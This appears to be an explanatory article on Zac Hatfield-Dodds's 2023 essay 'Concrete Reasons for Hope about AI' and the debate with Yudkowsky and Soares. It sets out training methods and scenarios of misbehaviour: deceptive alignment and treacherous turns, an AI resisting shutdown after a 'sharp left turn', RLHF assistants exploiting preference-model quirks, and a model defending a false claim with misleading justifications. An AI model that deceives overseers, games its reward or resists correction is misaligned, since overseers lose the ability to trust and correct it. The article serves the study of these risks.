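# Zac Hatfield-Dodds's "Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI"

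## The post and the debate it joined

*Concrete Reasons for Hope About AI* is an essay by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Australian software engineer and researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He posted it on 14 January 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early argument about the dangers of advanced AI. Its thesis is that nobody has enough evidence to be highly confident that AI will end in catastrophe, though Hatfield-Dodds allowed that the chance might be as high as 95%.

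People in this debate call such an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe a "P(doom)". It means little unless the person giving it defines doom. Hatfield-Dodds meant that AI comprehensively disempowers all humans before the end of the century, and he expected extinction to follow within decades. He thought human accident or misuse might turn out as badly, but he set those aside to concentrate on the technical problem.

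He wrote the essay to help "rebalance the emotional scales". Machine learning had been advancing fast without similarly striking results in safety, which had dampened the mood among people who worried about AI. He thought despair was neither useful nor worthwhile in itself. When a reader asked him to also list the truths he had filtered out because they did not further hope, he denied having written the essay that way. He replied that hope is an attitude to the facts rather than a claim about them, but that the essay's statement that near-certainty of doom is unjustified is a factual claim.

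### The author

Hatfield-Dodds came to AI from software testing. The programme entry for his talk *Sufficiently Advanced Testing with Hypothesis* lists him at the Australian National University's 3A Institute, and he helps to maintain Hypothesis, a free testing tool. He explained the idea behind it in Software Engineering Radio's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Property-Based Testing in Python* (2023). Programmers usually test code by writing down one input and checking that it produces the right output. With Hypothesis, they state a property that should hold for every valid input, such as that data is unchanged after being saved and loaded. The tool then generates inputs, a hundred by default, to look for one that violates the property. This catches cases the programmer never thought of, which are likely to be the same ones they overlooked when writing the code.

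He moved to San Francisco in 2021 to join Anthropic, breaking off a PhD he was enjoying and shutting down a startup built on a second testing tool, HypoFuzz. He took some consolation in releasing its code to the public. He wrote that he would not be in AI if it weren't for the risk of extinction. By late 2023 he led Anthropic's assurance team. In 2026 he was still on the company's technical staff and listed the PhD as ongoing.

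Readers may suspect bias in a hopeful essay about AI by an employee of an AI company. Hatfield-Dodds changed careers because he was alarmed about AI, which is some reason to doubt that he was biased, but he had also helped develop some of the methods whose progress he found encouraging. He said that the views were his own and not his employer's, and he tried to use "we" for things Anthropic had done and "I" for opinions.

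### The mood in January 2023

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was about six weeks old when the essay was posted. Hatfield-Dodds had drafted the essay before ChatGPT's release, and added in a footnote that the chatbot was still making headlines in mainstream newspapers. In their newsletter issue *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*, van der Merwe and Stafforini reported that month that Microsoft had put another $10 billion into OpenAI and that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take in releasing AI products. They also noted an estimate that the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, and summarized the essay as pushing back against recent pronouncements that catastrophe was pretty much inevitable.

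Those pronouncements were about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is very capable. Three posts from 2022 had set the tone. On 1 April Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a post known as "Death with Dignity" that humanity would not solve alignment and should aim to go down with slightly more of a fight. In June he followed with *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that, on the current course, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

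The pessimists set a modest standard for success. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said he would accept any powerful AGI that could do one pivotal piece of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares endorsed the same threshold. When they called the outlook bleak, they meant that present plans could not meet even this standard.

"Death with Dignity" divided its readers. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while another said that seeing it so strongly upvoted made them feel they were going crazy. A third put the chance of success at around 30%, and someone replied that they were always fascinated by estimates that were neither very low nor "it'll probably be fine". Hatfield-Dodds was arguing for that middle position, which few people held. He described his views as similar to Soares's, as he understood them, with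 two main differences. He thought there was too little evidence to predict confidently how hard the future problems would be, and he thought it was possible for careful labs to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves.

### How developers trained a language model

Most of the essay's evidence comes from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. At the time, developers built these models in two stages.

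The first stage is pretraining. A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens produces a model that encodes a good deal of information about the world, because that information helps to predict text. But the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam.

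The second stage turns this into an assistant. The usual method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, and Hatfield-Dodds is one of the paper's many authors. Paid crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, which offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that the researchers knew what to train against.

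These choices then trained a second model, the preference model, to give any reply a score *r*. In the standard formulation the scores have to predict the choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores mean people should prefer each reply half the time, and a two-point lead for A means they should prefer A about 88% of the time. In the last step, the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The team repeated the cycle roughly weekly, with new conversations from the latest models.

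All this was meant to produce an assistant that is "helpful, honest and harmless", or HHH, Anthropic's early summary of how an assistant should behave. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They did not focus on honesty, because they thought that techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it better. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, since the safest reply to many requests is a useless one. A preference model trained mainly on one of the two did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data largely fixed this, and larger models handled the mixture better.

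It worked better than people expected. Crowdworkers preferred the best resulting model's answers to those of professional writers hired by Anthropic about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this about real-world tasks.

They also measured a weakness in RLHF that matters for the debate. RLHF rewards whatever the preference model scores highly, but the preference model only approximates what people want. To measure how far the two diverge, the team split its data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one model and used the other to check the results. Both models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's quirks. Larger preference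 models were more robust, but overfitting still grew as training continued.

### Anthropic's four pillars

A group of researchers founded Anthropic in early 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a company raise money from investors while putting its mission ahead of their profits. Hatfield-Dodds described safety as the reason the company exists and divided its work into four pillars.

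Anthropic's training of models close to the state of the art needs the most defending, because it means a company worried about powerful AI is helping to build it. Hatfield-Dodds argued that safety research should apply to cutting-edge systems, and that Anthropic had found many alignment techniques work only at large scales. He also thought it vital to watch capabilities emerge as models grow, either as a basis for continuing carefully or as evidence that continuing would be immediately risky.

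The RLHF paper supports the point about scale. After RLHF, small models did worse on a wide range of standard language tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on the same tests when given no worked examples, and no worse when given some. Anyone who had experimented only on small models would have wrongly concluded that alignment training makes large models less capable too. This is good evidence for working with large models, but weaker evidence for working with the largest, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

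Anthropic made the same case in its strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, which drew objections in the comments. One reader thought that the ostensibly safety-minded Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding each other up. Another replied that Anthropic deserved credit for holding back its chatbot, Claude, when it could have released it before ChatGPT. A more awkward objection started from Anthropic's own premise that new abilities appear unpredictably with scale. The company's researchers had noted that models can barely add three-digit numbers until, at a slightly larger size, they get about 80% right. The commenter argued that dangerous abilities could appear just as unpredictably, so the prudent course is to stop scaling and study existing models.

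The next pillar was direct alignment research. Researchers had many proposals for aligning advanced AI and could at last test a good number of them, but only on models near the state of the art. Anthropic's practice was to make the safest model it could with current techniques, then describe its failures for other researchers and policymakers. The company used RLHF as its baseline. On top of that, it was trying out constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and scalable supervision, which looks for ways to help people judge work too difficult for them to check unaided. It was also using models to help write tests for other models.

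Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Developers can read every parameter of a model, but training set those numbers, not a programmer, so reading them explains nothing by itself. Researchers try to find out which internal patterns represent which concepts, and how one pattern leads to another as the model produces an answer. Hatfield-Dodds hoped that a full understanding would let people rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. RLHF can't rule this out because it relies on the model's answers, and a deceptive model would give good ones. He thought even limited insight would be valuable as an independent check on the other methods, and perhaps as a second chance if they failed.

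Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much the company would need that second chance. One of them, replying to comments on *Core Views*, said that opinion inside the company averaged out to something like a uniform spread, from worlds where alignment is easy to worlds where it is practically impossible, with little evidence so far to shift it. The same person called even a one-in-three chance of the worst case "absolutely terrifying", and said the first goal in such a world was to recognize that we are in it. Interpretability was the company's high-risk bet for recognizing this.

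The last pillar was policy and communications. Hatfield-Dodds expected AI to keep improving and its effects on employment, the economy and cybersecurity to grow quickly. He thought it would help in any scenario if governments were well informed and had reason to trust what the labs told them.

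## The eight reasons for hope

Hatfield-Dodds listed his reasons separately, with a paragraph or two on each, but together they make an argument. Alignment research was going better than he had expected. The task may be smaller than people fear, and developers can stop if they aren't succeeding. He also thought the pessimists had a weak case for expecting a sudden failure.

### Research is going well

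Hatfield-Dodds's first reason was that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest was working. Anthropic had made far more progress than he would have predicted a year earlier, and he saw no sign of a slowdown. He admitted that this approach omits several vital pieces of the alignment problem, but he would be "pretty happy" if it led to AI that always shuts down on command and never causes a catastrophe.

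The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller in larger preference models. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy at judging helpfulness, while one with 52 billion parameters lost only 1.5%.

There was progress on honesty too. An honest assistant needs to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to do this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They first tested calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and better calibrated than small ones. The team then trained models to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This is the probability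 that the model will answer a given question correctly. Models trained only on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming questions they would get right, though their probabilities were often far off.

But Hatfield-Dodds warned that models still failed on harder tasks and wherever human supervision during training had been weak, and that some invented a series of misleading justifications when people questioned their inconsistent answers. Bai and colleagues gave a mild example. A researcher asked their model whether five is greater than seven, and it said yes. When the researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, the model replied that this was true of addition but that it was comparing the numbers "in isolation", and then called five the smaller number.

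Hatfield-Dodds thought the likely cause was shallow supervision during training, in which people challenged a model's claim once and accepted a reply that defended or adjusted it. When someone pressed harder, the model kept defending or adjusting its claim until its replies became absurd. Bai and colleagues saw a broader limit of RLHF. Human feedback can only penalize errors that people notice, so it may stop discouraging errors once they become subtle enough.

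The worst version of this problem is a "treacherous turn", in which a deceptively aligned AI turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Hatfield-Dodds still worried about this, but he thought scalable supervision and model-based red-teaming could plausibly help catch it early. Model-based red-teaming uses one model to search for inputs that make another misbehave.

The second reason is that hardly anyone had tried yet. There are strong theoretical arguments that alignment is difficult. One is that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, since both help it achieve the goal. Researchers had little practical success to counter these arguments, but they had been able to work with general-purpose models for only a few years, and in only a few labs. Hatfield-Dodds added that engineers have often found an easy, or at least useful, practical version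 of a problem that is very hard in theory.

One of his examples was the SMT solver, a tool that software engineers use to check programs. The engineer gives it a list of conditions, and it either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Solvers routinely handle formulas with many thousands of variables, although even 100 yes-or-no variables have 2^100 possible combinations, or about 10^30. Most computer scientists doubt that any method is fast for every formula, because the problem is NP-complete and such a method would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems. But formulas from real programs have a lot of structure, so the solver can discard enormous blocks of combinations at once.

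His other example was the CAP theorem, which concerns databases spread over several machines. If the connection between the machines fails, the database can't both answer every request and keep all its copies in agreement. Engineers found ways to work within this limit. Some use data types that let the copies diverge and merge cleanly later. Google's Spanner keeps its copies in agreement and relies on a network that seldom fails.

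These examples show that a frightening theorem doesn't always mean a frightening engineering problem, but not that alignment has an easy version. When a solver can't handle a formula, it runs out of time and the engineer knows. A model whose alignment training has failed may give no such sign, which matters for safety.

Researchers had tested few of their proposals for scalable supervision, but an Anthropic experiment from November 2022 gives some idea of what early attempts could achieve. The experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check the results against what experts would say.

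The team tried the simplest possible method, letting people chat with the model. On difficult exam questions, people working alone got 57.2% right and the model at its best got 65.6%, but people using the model got 75.4%. In a second task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. They scored 48.6% alone, the model scored 66.9% alone, and people using the model scored 76.8%. Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic. Some checked whether the model contradicted itself by asking about each possible answer in a new conversation.

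Bowman and colleagues did not think this method would be good enough for more capable systems. They had shown participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible for questions nobody can answer. They had also left out one participant from each group of five for doing too well alone. And participants sometimes believed falsehoods that were stated confidently. When their combined answer to an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

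Interpretability was the third area going better than Hatfield-Dodds had expected. He thought the field was still doing fundamental science, but that researchers understood transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, far better than in early 2020.

Anthropic's work on "induction heads" is an example of this understanding. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head then looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and then "The cat" again, the induction head favours "sat". It applies this rule to any sequence, including random ones, so it isn't just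 recalling common phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers throughout training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same time as models suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, switching them off removed much of this ability, which is good evidence that they cause it. The evidence for large models, the ones that matter for safety, was mostly correlational.

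A further obstacle is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that a neuron is active doesn't tell a researcher which of them the model has detected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation based on experiments with tiny networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, though not necessarily all.

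Hatfield-Dodds conceded that polysemanticity ruled out the best case. But he was encouraged that some of the same patterns had appeared in both image networks and transformers, which suggested that the findings might apply to future designs. Redwood Research, Conjecture and DeepMind, among others, had also taken up the work. He allowed that the field could stop making progress or produce results too late, and in the comments he put the chance of having good enough tools in time at between 0 and 40%. The field has grown much larger since, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it.

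### The task may be smaller than feared

Many stories of AI catastrophe involve a system that pursues a result by any means. Outcome-based training encourages this because it rewards a model for the result, regardless of how the model reached it. Process-based training instead rewards the individual steps or trains the model to imitate them. Hatfield-Dodds thought that developers could limit or avoid outcome-based training. He expected process-based systems to be safer and easier to audit, and thought they might be more capable where feedback is very scarce.

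Hatfield-Dodds thought a model trained on steps that people understand could plausibly reach superhuman performance. Even if it never got far beyond people, a system as skilled as the best humans in every field at once, and far faster and cheaper, would be "incredibly valuable". Developers would then have less reason to take the more dangerous approach.

DeepMind had just compared the two approaches by training a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school mathematics (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*). One version imitated step-by-step solutions written by people. Another wrote its own solutions and learned from those that ended in the right answer. The first got 22.3% of final answers wrong, almost the same as the second's 23.5%.

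The two versions differed in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, human raters found a mistake in the reasoning in 11.4% from the step-by-step version and 19.8% from the outcome-based version. One outcome-based solution included the statement that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so both percentages are rough.

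Uesato and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for process-based training. If developers reward an assistant for its users' overall satisfaction, it can score well by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits when the assistant takes it, a later change in their preferences does not increase the reward for that action. The assistant might still influence its users, but training would not give it an incentive to.

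The benefit may be greater outside mathematics. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in mathematics, whereas manipulating people can be a very good way to get high ratings from them. But process-based training requires someone who understands the steps. Engineers can reward a computer-chip layout for using little power without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision takes an expert. The hope of superhuman performance depends on people being able to judge the steps in work beyond any human expert, which can't be tested with school mathematics.

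The fifth reason is about the first transformative AI, which in this debate means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Hatfield-Dodds argued that this system needs to be corrigible, which means that it lets people correct it or shut it down. If it has faults, developers can then turn it off, rebuild it and try again. It therefore need not be a "perfectly aligned sovereign", an AI that people could trust to run things by itself indefinitely.

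In the meantime, its job is limited to helping end the period of acute risk, when any careless developer might cause a catastrophe. It might do this by speeding up alignment research or by making new policies possible. The pessimists' standard of success was also modest, as Yudkowsky's fifty-percent threshold shows, so the two sides disagreed less about what would count as success than about how hard it is to achieve. Corrigibility had not yet been achieved, and Hatfield-Dodds agreed in the comments that reliable shutdown was still missing.

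### Developers can stop

Hatfield-Dodds argued that even if alignment fails, a developer can still notice and stop training before it leads to disaster, because models improve gradually and can be tested along the way. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and he said that scaling laws predict the test results of these checkpoints quite precisely, even for models more capable than any used to work out the laws.

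A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. The usual measure is loss, the model's average error at predicting text. For computing power *C*, the law has roughly this form:

loss = *a* × *C*^(−α)

Here *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. If α were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power would lower the loss by about 11%. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues reported that such laws had held over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations.

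But developers can forecast a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. Hatfield-Dodds was a co-author of that paper, and half of it is about surprise. In one of its examples, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day. They also warned that developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to type an input that brings it out.

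This makes the tests more important than the forecasts. Hatfield-Dodds thought developers could write sensitive tests for many kinds of worrying behaviour, and that they should look beyond the text a model produces. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can measure how likely it is to give a dangerous reply, even if it would do so only once in a million attempts. They can also examine its internal activity with interpretability tools. He insisted that developers should never train against those tools, since a model might then learn to hide its bad behaviour from them instead of stopping it.

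Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers should stop training "unless you have a strong positive case for safety", so a lack of warning signs is not enough to continue. He said he would aim to stop well before he had concrete reason to think a model dangerous, and wanted several layers of defence in case he was wrong. Abilities can appear abruptly, as three-digit addition did, so a developer who waits for a warning may get it late.

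Seventh, Hatfield-Dodds believed that many people and institutions respond to evidence. He often met people who had followed AI safety from a distance for years until a particular result, such as GPT-3 or the protein-folding system AlphaFold, persuaded them to get involved. One company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on, but he thought that if a major lab saw something that really scared it, the others would agree to halt work on new capabilities until somebody had investigated properly. In the comments he guessed that this could gain 6 to 24 months.

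He acknowledged that announcing a pause would effectively tell the world that AGI was imminent, which could attract many less careful developers, and that competition law might forbid rivals from agreeing to stop. He was confident that these problems were manageable, but he didn't say how. His evidence is also weaker here than elsewhere, because it concerns individuals who changed careers, whereas a moratorium would require competing companies to give up revenue and a possible lead.

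### The sharp left turn

All this assumes that what people learn from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones. Soares's sharp left turn would make that assumption false.

The prediction relies on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced minds that could do far more than survive on the savannah, such as build rockets. But humans did not come to care about leaving as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. If training an AI resembles evolution, the AI's capabilities may generalize in the same way while the goals its developers wanted do not.

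Hatfield-Dodds thought people had asserted this more than argued for it. Evolution is the only known example of how human-level intelligence develops, but he considered it uninformative about AI. Unlike natural selection, researchers can look ahead, and they can inspect a mind partway through its development and change their method. He hoped they would study the question directly in AI systems, though he expected the results to be hard to interpret.

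In Hatfield-Dodds's experience, helpfulness and harmlessness from RLHF had generalized to new domains at least as well as capabilities had, and he didn't share the intuition that this was very likely to change. He called this evidence anecdotal, and the published results were mixed. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF on ordinary conversation made their programming models better at writing code, although the feedback included no code. But RLHF didn't improve the models' performance when the prompt contained buggy code, where a thoroughly aligned model would still do its best to write correct code.

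Hatfield-Dodds thought failures of alignment to generalize were serious and likely enough that developers should watch for them specifically. He denied only that a sharp left turn was anywhere near certain.

### A range from 15% to 95%

Hatfield-Dodds ended with his P(doom). He thought the evidence behind any such estimate was tenuous, and that any value from 0.15 to 0.95 was consistent with that evidence and reasonable starting assumptions. He had tried to give a narrower range but couldn't find one he would endorse.

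The range is so wide because he didn't know what kind of problem alignment is. It might be like the steam engine, which engineers got working by trial and error long before physicists had a good theory of heat. It might be like getting more energy out of nuclear fusion than goes in, where scientists know the physics but have needed decades of expensive work. Or it might be like P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which computer scientists haven't settled since 1971. He thought it could be even harder. People would probably solve a problem like the steam engine in time, but probably not one like P versus NP.

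Someone unsure which of these is right could take a weighted average. Equal weights on a 15%, a 50% and a 95% chance of doom would give about 53%. But the result depends on the weights, and Hatfield-Dodds didn't think he had grounds for choosing them. So his range is best read as the estimates he thought a reasonable person could hold. Its midpoint, 55%, has no special significance, and he said in the comments that he found 0.1 less credible than 0.9.

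The range of 15% to 95% for the chance of doom excludes near-certainty, such as an estimate of 99%. It also excludes the view that the danger is remote, since even 15% is nearly a one-in-six chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future. But it leaves most of the argument open, because the odds of doom at the two ends, about 3 to 17 and 19 to 1, differ by a factor of more than 100. Someone who put the chance of doom at 90% could accept Hatfield-Dodds's conclusion without changing that estimate.

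## The pessimists' case and the objections in the comments

Yudkowsky and Soares thought alignment was possible, but they were pessimistic because of the conditions in which people would have to work on it. Soares complained that people kept misreading him as saying it was impossible. He thought it was about as hard as other scientific fields that people had mastered. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months.

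### The first critical try

Scientists normally learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that they can't do this with a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, because nobody would survive the failure to learn from it. He called the first time anyone runs such a system the "first critical try". Researchers can still learn from weaker systems beforehand.

The first method for solving a problem is seldom the best. For decades, most neural networks used a function called the sigmoid to compute each neuron's output, and it worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually switched to max(*x*, 0), which is simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky expected the first alignment methods to work badly too, and he expected that researchers would not have decades to replace them.

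Yudkowsky also thought there was a deadline, because he guessed that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. He therefore thought a careful developer would need an AI that could do something drastic enough to stop the others, and that any AI able to do that would be dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds hoped a corrigible AI could end the danger by helping with research or policy, but Yudkowsky didn't believe such modest help would be enough.

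### Why good results with weak models didn't reassure them

Developers can't train a model by letting it do lethal things and marking them wrong. They have to train it where its mistakes are survivable and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where a mistake would be lethal.

A more capable model also has options that a weaker one lacks. A model that cannot overpower its developers never faces a real choice about whether to do so. Developers can simulate that choice in a toy setting and train the model to refuse, but Yudkowsky expected the resulting patch to break in a much smarter system.

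Some alignment problems may appear only once systems become more capable. Yudkowsky's example was a system deliberately deceiving its developers. If all the alignment problems of superintelligence were ranked by how capable a system must be before each one appears, and deception fell in the middle, about half the problems would first appear in systems that might already be deceiving their developers.

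The pessimists expected capabilities to carry over better than alignment mainly because the world corrects mistaken beliefs. A model with a false belief makes bad predictions, and training then corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every test but differs from them elsewhere. Soares compared capabilities to a well that many kinds of training slide a model into, because the same habits of accurate thinking and planning are useful for almost any task. Those habits are also useful for almost any goal, so acquiring them doesn't determine which goal the model has.

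The problem is worse for corrigibility, because a system can seldom achieve its goal after someone shuts it down. Yudkowsky compared training a capable AI to accept shutdown with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to make one exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. The training might work on familiar problems but fail on new ones.

Soares illustrated this with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its staff train AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, leave the game when asked and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn, and its skills carry over to the real world without its willingness to be shut down.

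So the pessimists expected weak models to behave well too. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. For the hypothesis that alignment will carry over to powerful systems, against the hypothesis that it won't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if it will) / P(evidence if it won't)

If both hypotheses give a 90% chance that today's models will behave well, the ratio of those chances is 1, so seeing the models behave well doesn't change anyone's odds. Soares knew that this made his view look unfalsifiable, and replied that he was naming in advance what he wouldn't count as evidence. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that AIs passing some threshold of capability without a sharp left turn might too.

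That is a fair answer, but if good behaviour in weak models is not evidence about stronger ones, it doesn't support pessimism either. The pessimists' confidence then has to come from the theoretical argument and from human evolution, their only real example.

### The dispute over evolution

A commenter on Soares's post argued that AI training resembles evolution in only some ways, and that any successful alignment method will exploit one of the differences, so we can't tell from the human example which methods will fail. The commenter also asked why an AI should be determined in pursuing goals by the time it becomes a superhuman scientist, even if the two abilities have the same underlying structure. The commenter's analogy was that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy did not let people create huge amounts of matter.

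Hatfield-Dodds's own objection was that researchers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can supervise. Some later pessimists accepted part of this. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach much in detail. Instead, he offered a story in which a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have many descendants, so she gives them a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, tests them in Africa and adjusts them. She then leaves, and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, contraception and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

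Ev had foresight and ran tests, but the result still surprised her. People's brains had barely changed in that time, but their surroundings had, because people come up with ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build on them. Byrnes thought the public models of the time could not yet do all of this by themselves to any significant degree. He expected later models to, and that was what he meant by a sharp left turn, which need not happen overnight.

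Byrnes also set out the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, which he attributed to Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge. Knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things nobody can do yet.

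Byrnes thought this worked only if the AI's good motives survived while it kept changing its own concepts and options. He acknowledged that Ev's absence for 100,000 years was a big weakness in his analogy, since people can watch their AIs much more closely. But he doubted that people would stay involved in every step once AIs could make discoveries without them, and he leaned pessimistic. His story is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds's point about foresight but a much weaker one to his point about supervision, at least as long as people do supervise.

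### Warning shots

Hatfield-Dodds also relied on people responding to evidence. Soares, posting as So8res, had argued against a version of this hope in October 2022 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). A "warning shot" is an AI accident bad enough to frighten people but not bad enough to wipe them out. Soares treated COVID-19 as a practice run. The pandemic had killed many millions of people, yet governments still funded gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a few researchers wanted to do that work, and no large industry depended on it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Since governments had failed in the easier case, Soares saw little reason to expect them to respond well to an AI warning shot.

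Daniel Kokotajlo replied that governments can fail at something easy and succeed at something harder, and suggested keeping perhaps 10% hope. Under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, another reader listed cases where governments had acted sensibly or at least forcefully, including the response to the Y2K bug and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Someone defending Soares answered that he thought AI was harder than any of these, and that he put more hope in companies than in governments.

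Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah thought the post had missed the main use of a warning shot, which was to change what AI companies do. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland made quick guesses at the chance that a warning shot would happen and lead to a good outcome. Larsen gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance of happening, an 80% chance of then shifting enough effort into alignment to matter, and a 70% chance of that being sufficient, for a total of under 6%. Lifland thought a warning shot much more likely, at 75%, but still expected little good from it. He gave only a 5% chance that even a well-prepared response would change the outcome, and with his other figures the total came to 0.66%.

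### Are his views really like Soares's?

Hatfield-Dodds had described his views as similar to Soares's. The longest comment on his essay disputed this reason by reason, based on Soares's writing. According to the commenter, Soares would not consider success with helpful, harmless and honest models very informative about AGI. He would accept that more experiments were now possible, but say that they couldn't reach the deadliest problems until very little time was left. He was probably much less optimistic about how useful interpretability would be. He also expected a sharp left turn, which the commenter thought caused several of the other disagreements.

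The commenter also found it odd that Hatfield-Dodds admitted this research left out vital pieces of alignment, but hoped it might still lead to AI that never caused a catastrophe. Soares thinks those missing pieces are exactly what is needed to prevent one.

Hatfield-Dodds conceded that researchers still lacked reliable shutdown and a way to avoid catastrophe, though he thought they had made some progress towards both. He wrote that AI labs were right to think both that their current models posed no serious immediate risk of catastrophe and that the labs were not yet cautious enough to build riskier ones safely. He thought they could become cautious enough if they invested in it.

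He also agreed that there would probably be very little time for experiments on the deadliest problems, perhaps two years "if very fortunate" and days or even seconds in bad cases. This is a serious concession because the essay relies on developers noticing trouble and stopping, and if they had only seconds, they would need to have stopped already. He still expected researchers to learn more from earlier experiments than Soares did, largely because he thought a sharp left turn was less likely.

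He said he generally agreed with Soares's post on warning shots. The moratorium he had in mind was among labs, not governments. This position is close to Hubinger's and Shah's, and it avoids most of the argument from COVID-19. But the pause would then depend on companies he had just described as not yet cautious enough.

Hatfield-Dodds had discussed his views with Soares over lunch at a conference a few months earlier. He remembered them agreeing about the current situation and what the evidence showed so far, but not about how likely very capable systems were to cause a catastrophe. After going through the commenter's list, he wrote that perhaps he shouldn't call their views similar.

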